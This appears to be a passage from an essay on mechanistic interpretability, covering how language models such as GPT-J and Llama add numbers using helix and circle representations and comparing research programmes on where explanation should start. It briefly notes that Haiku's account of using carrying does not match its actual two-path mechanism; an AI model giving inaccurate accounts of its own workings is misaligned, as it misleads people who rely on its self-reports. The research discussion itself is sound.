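"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that a model represents each number by its position on a line and on four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the position goes round once every ten numbers, so it corresponds to the last digit. A line and a circle together make a helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle, as in the clock method for modular addition.

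| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What this angle means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are about 95 |

The last row is only approximate in practice, because neighbouring numbers are just 3.6 degrees apart on that circle and a little noise could cause one to be mistaken for another.

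To test the helix, the researchers replaced GPT-J's activations for a number with a fitted nine-term helix. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the original activations. A general statistical summary with nine dimensions raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial of the same size by 3.1. A helix for the sum also fitted the activations at the end of the prompt well, though less well in Llama than in the other two models.

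They also traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 combine these into a helix for the sum, which later layers turn into an answer. When they replaced the inputs of the most important units with formulas based on the same periods, the network kept about 75% of the performance it had with those units' real inputs.

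The researchers couldn't isolate the addition step, where GPT-J combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. They suspect that the network multiplies sines and cosines, but the pizza method shows that a network can combine angles in other ways. We can still run their explanation without GPT-J by adding the angles directly. This always gives the right answer, so it doesn't predict which fifth of the sums GPT-J gets wrong.

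It does help explain the size of the errors. If we score each possible answer to 36 + 59 on the four circles with equal weights, 95 gets 4, 85 and 105 each get 3.81, and 94 gets only 1.12. Noise should therefore often produce answers off by exactly 10. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high.

A forgotten carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among these errors. The circles fit this result better than the schoolbook method does, though they don't explain why low answers are more common than high ones.

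A simple line fits GPT-J's representations of numbers almost perfectly. But when the researchers added numbers along this line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. Adding along a line requires very precise positions. The circles tolerate more noise because a small circle only has to distinguish a few positions.

### One process in three vocabularies

The three accounts sound incompatible, and Nikankin and colleagues argue against the idea that models use a single algorithm. But much of what each account describes has a counterpart in the others:

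| Property of the sum | Features | Units | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | "Ends in 6" plus "ends in 9" gives "ends in 5" | Rules for digit patterns | Circle with period 10 |
| Odd or even | Follows from the last digit | Rules for remainders after dividing by 2 | Circle with period 2 |
| Rough size | "The sum is near 92" | Rules for ranges | Circle with period 100, and the line |

A rule can follow directly from a circle. Suppose a unit reads the circle with period 10 in the direction of 5. Its input is 1 for sums that end in 5, 0.81 for sums that end in 4 or 6, and lower for the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, the unit follows the rule "active when the sum ends in 5". The helix explains how the unit can respond to a property of the sum without receiving the sum, which the rule leaves out.

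*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this connection. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February, even though the model represents the months on a circle and might be expected to move six places around it. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from this question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14.

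In one layer, 28 units (about 0.2% of the layer) do this addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. The units fall into clusters, and each cluster computes the sum on a circle with a different period. The same units can therefore appear both in a list of rules and in an account based on circles.

The swaps also raised the probability of 114. The circles can explain this, since 14 and 114 have the same position on any circle whose period divides 100 exactly, and something else has to distinguish them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds for these questions because they never require them.

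Their account can also locate an error. The model often fails on questions like which month is twenty months after October. But in 63% of the swaps that used activations from month questions it had answered wrongly, those activations contained the right sum, which is 30 in the October example. The model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into the right month.

Some differences between the accounts remain. Nikankin and colleagues' rules for arithmetic include remainders after division by numbers such as 7 and 13, which don't correspond to any of the four circles. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles' signals ten times as strong to change the model's answers reliably, so later layers probably use other information too. Nobody has shown that Haiku's two paths use circles.

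Different models may also add differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained only on addition, whether circles appear depends on how the text is divided into tokens. If an answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute remainders modulo 1,000, which leads to circles. If the answer is a single token, several methods work, and the training algorithm affects which representation develops. Longer sums may involve other mechanisms. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work in which errors in sums of about ten digits tended to be off by one, because noise pushed a carry signal across the boundary between two digits.

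### Starting from the parts

This case is a good argument for researchers who want to reverse-engineer networks completely. Neither Haiku's correct answer nor its description of its method suggests that it uses two paths. Starting from the parts can reveal a mechanism that nobody thought to look for, and a complete account would also cover behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

This programme needs the assumption that people can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. They also accept that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty heuristics, so parts of a network could have no neat explanation.

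Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject this optimism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that a huge network can be compressed into an explanation a person could understand, and they add that years of effort have produced few practical results. Scientists who study other complex systems, such as the weather, don't try to follow every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting with large-scale patterns and working down only where necessary.

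The work on addition partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. Kantamneni and Tegmark had to keep about 4,600 units active for the model to get 80% of prompts right with all the others held at average values, and they still couldn't isolate the main calculation. But a network that can't be summarised as a whole can still contain mechanisms that are easy to summarise. The later discovery of 28 units that add numbers across several tasks is the kind of progress Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt, although two-digit addition is much simpler than most of what people want to explain.

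Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that looking for mechanisms isn't reductionist, because mechanisms exist at many levels of organisation and a description of the smallest parts isn't automatically the real explanation. This defends the search for mechanisms but gives up the requirement that researchers start from the smallest parts, which leaves less to disagree about.

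Marr's scheme doesn't settle where to start either, because people apply it to networks differently. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a model's matrix multiplications as a well-defined computer algorithm, so in their usage engineers already know the algorithm by which GPT-J adds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the multiplications at the implementational level, so in their usage the algorithm was still unknown when Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for it.

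### Starting from representations or beliefs

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues proposed starting the analysis of a network with patterns of activation across many units. To find a pattern for honesty, for example, they gave a model contrasting prompts and looked for a direction that separated its activations. They could then track the activations along this direction as the model processed new text, or add the direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. This lets researchers study a property without first finding every part of the model that contributes to it.

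However, a pattern that researchers can find easily may not be the one the model uses. For example, the circle of months is present in the model's activations and seems well suited to questions about months, but Feucht and colleagues could detect it at the end of the prompt only several layers after the model had added the numbers. Researchers also change activations to see what happens, but a successful intervention doesn't show how the model computes the property, because a direction could change the model's behaviour even if the model normally uses something else.

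In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers asks for explanations at a still higher level, in terms of an AI system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting a door to be open. People explain each other this way, and someone deciding whether to trust an AI system would want to know what it believes and what it is trying to do. Chalmers challenges researchers to build a system for "thought logging", which would record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time.

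A thought log for 36 + 59 might record the goal of giving the sum and the belief that the sum is 95. It could leave out how the model adds, much as Newell's knowledge level leaves out a chess program's code. The model's reply about carrying is harder to classify, because it could express a false belief about the model's own method or imitate a human explanation without expressing any belief. To decide which, researchers would need to know what makes a pattern of activations count as a belief.

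Williams and colleagues think philosophers can help with this problem. They distinguish a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, which is what it represents. The circle with period 10 is a vehicle, and its content is something like "the last digit". Finding the vehicle isn't enough to establish its content, and even a representation with the right content needn't be a belief. A feature for 95 could be active because the model accepts 95 as the answer or because it is considering 95 but will reject it. A useful thought log would have to distinguish these cases.

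### Letting the task decide

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, and colleagues at Google DeepMind moved away from complete reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They recommend choosing a problem that matters for AI safety, trying simple methods first, and measuring progress on a task with a clear result. Researchers would then work out a detailed mechanism only when simpler methods aren't enough.

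Their best argument is that such tasks provide a check that explanations often lack. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to rules, but that number doesn't establish how useful the rules are, which a task can do. A calculator is the most useful tool for catching wrong sums. But Feucht and colleagues' result would help reduce errors on questions about months, because it suggests looking at the step that turns a sum into a month.

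Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, argued the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that fully understanding how networks work is still worth pursuing and that research on sparse circuits is making progress. The strongest objection to the pragmatic approach is that tasks only test for problems researchers already know how to measure. A method could do well on today's tasks and fail on a future model with an unfamiliar mechanism. Pragmatists can reply that incomplete reverse engineering has the same weakness, since the unexplained part could be what causes trouble.

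The two sides disagree more about how to spend research time than about addition. Feucht and colleagues combined both approaches by working out a mechanism in detail and testing it on several tasks. They needed the tests on months and weekdays to show that the model uses the same units for all the tasks, and an explanation of those units to show where some of the mistakes come from.

### Standards for choosing a level

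In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) think researchers should treat the choice of level as a hypothesis. Examining only units will produce a description in terms of units, and looking only for circles may turn up circles. They recommend checking the levels on either side of the chosen one. If a unit seems important, researchers should check whether the same calculation is spread across many units. If they find a large-scale pattern, they should check whether a few units are enough to produce it.

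Hu and colleagues also list several inferences that need separate evidence. A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use, such as the circle of months when the model added. And, as Vilas and colleagues also warned, showing that a component affects the answer doesn't show what it does. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to say in advance what operation they think a component performs, and to derive predictions that would distinguish this from other possibilities. Replacing "6 and 9" with "9 and 9" was a good test by this standard, because the hypothesis predicted a particular wrong year. A fall in accuracy alone would have been compatible with many explanations.

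Even with such standards, people may disagree about whether a network has one correct explanation. Williams and colleagues deny that a network has a single true decomposition, and would judge each description by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a unique underlying explanation, and that researchers can judge their own explanations against it.

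This makes little practical difference where the rules and circles can be translated into each other. It matters for the rules about remainders after division by 7 or 13, which have no counterpart among the four circles. Researchers could disable only the units that match one of these rules. If the model then failed mainly on the problems the rule applies to, the description based on circles would be missing part of the mechanism. If it failed just as often on other problems, the rule would probably be a poor description of what those units do.
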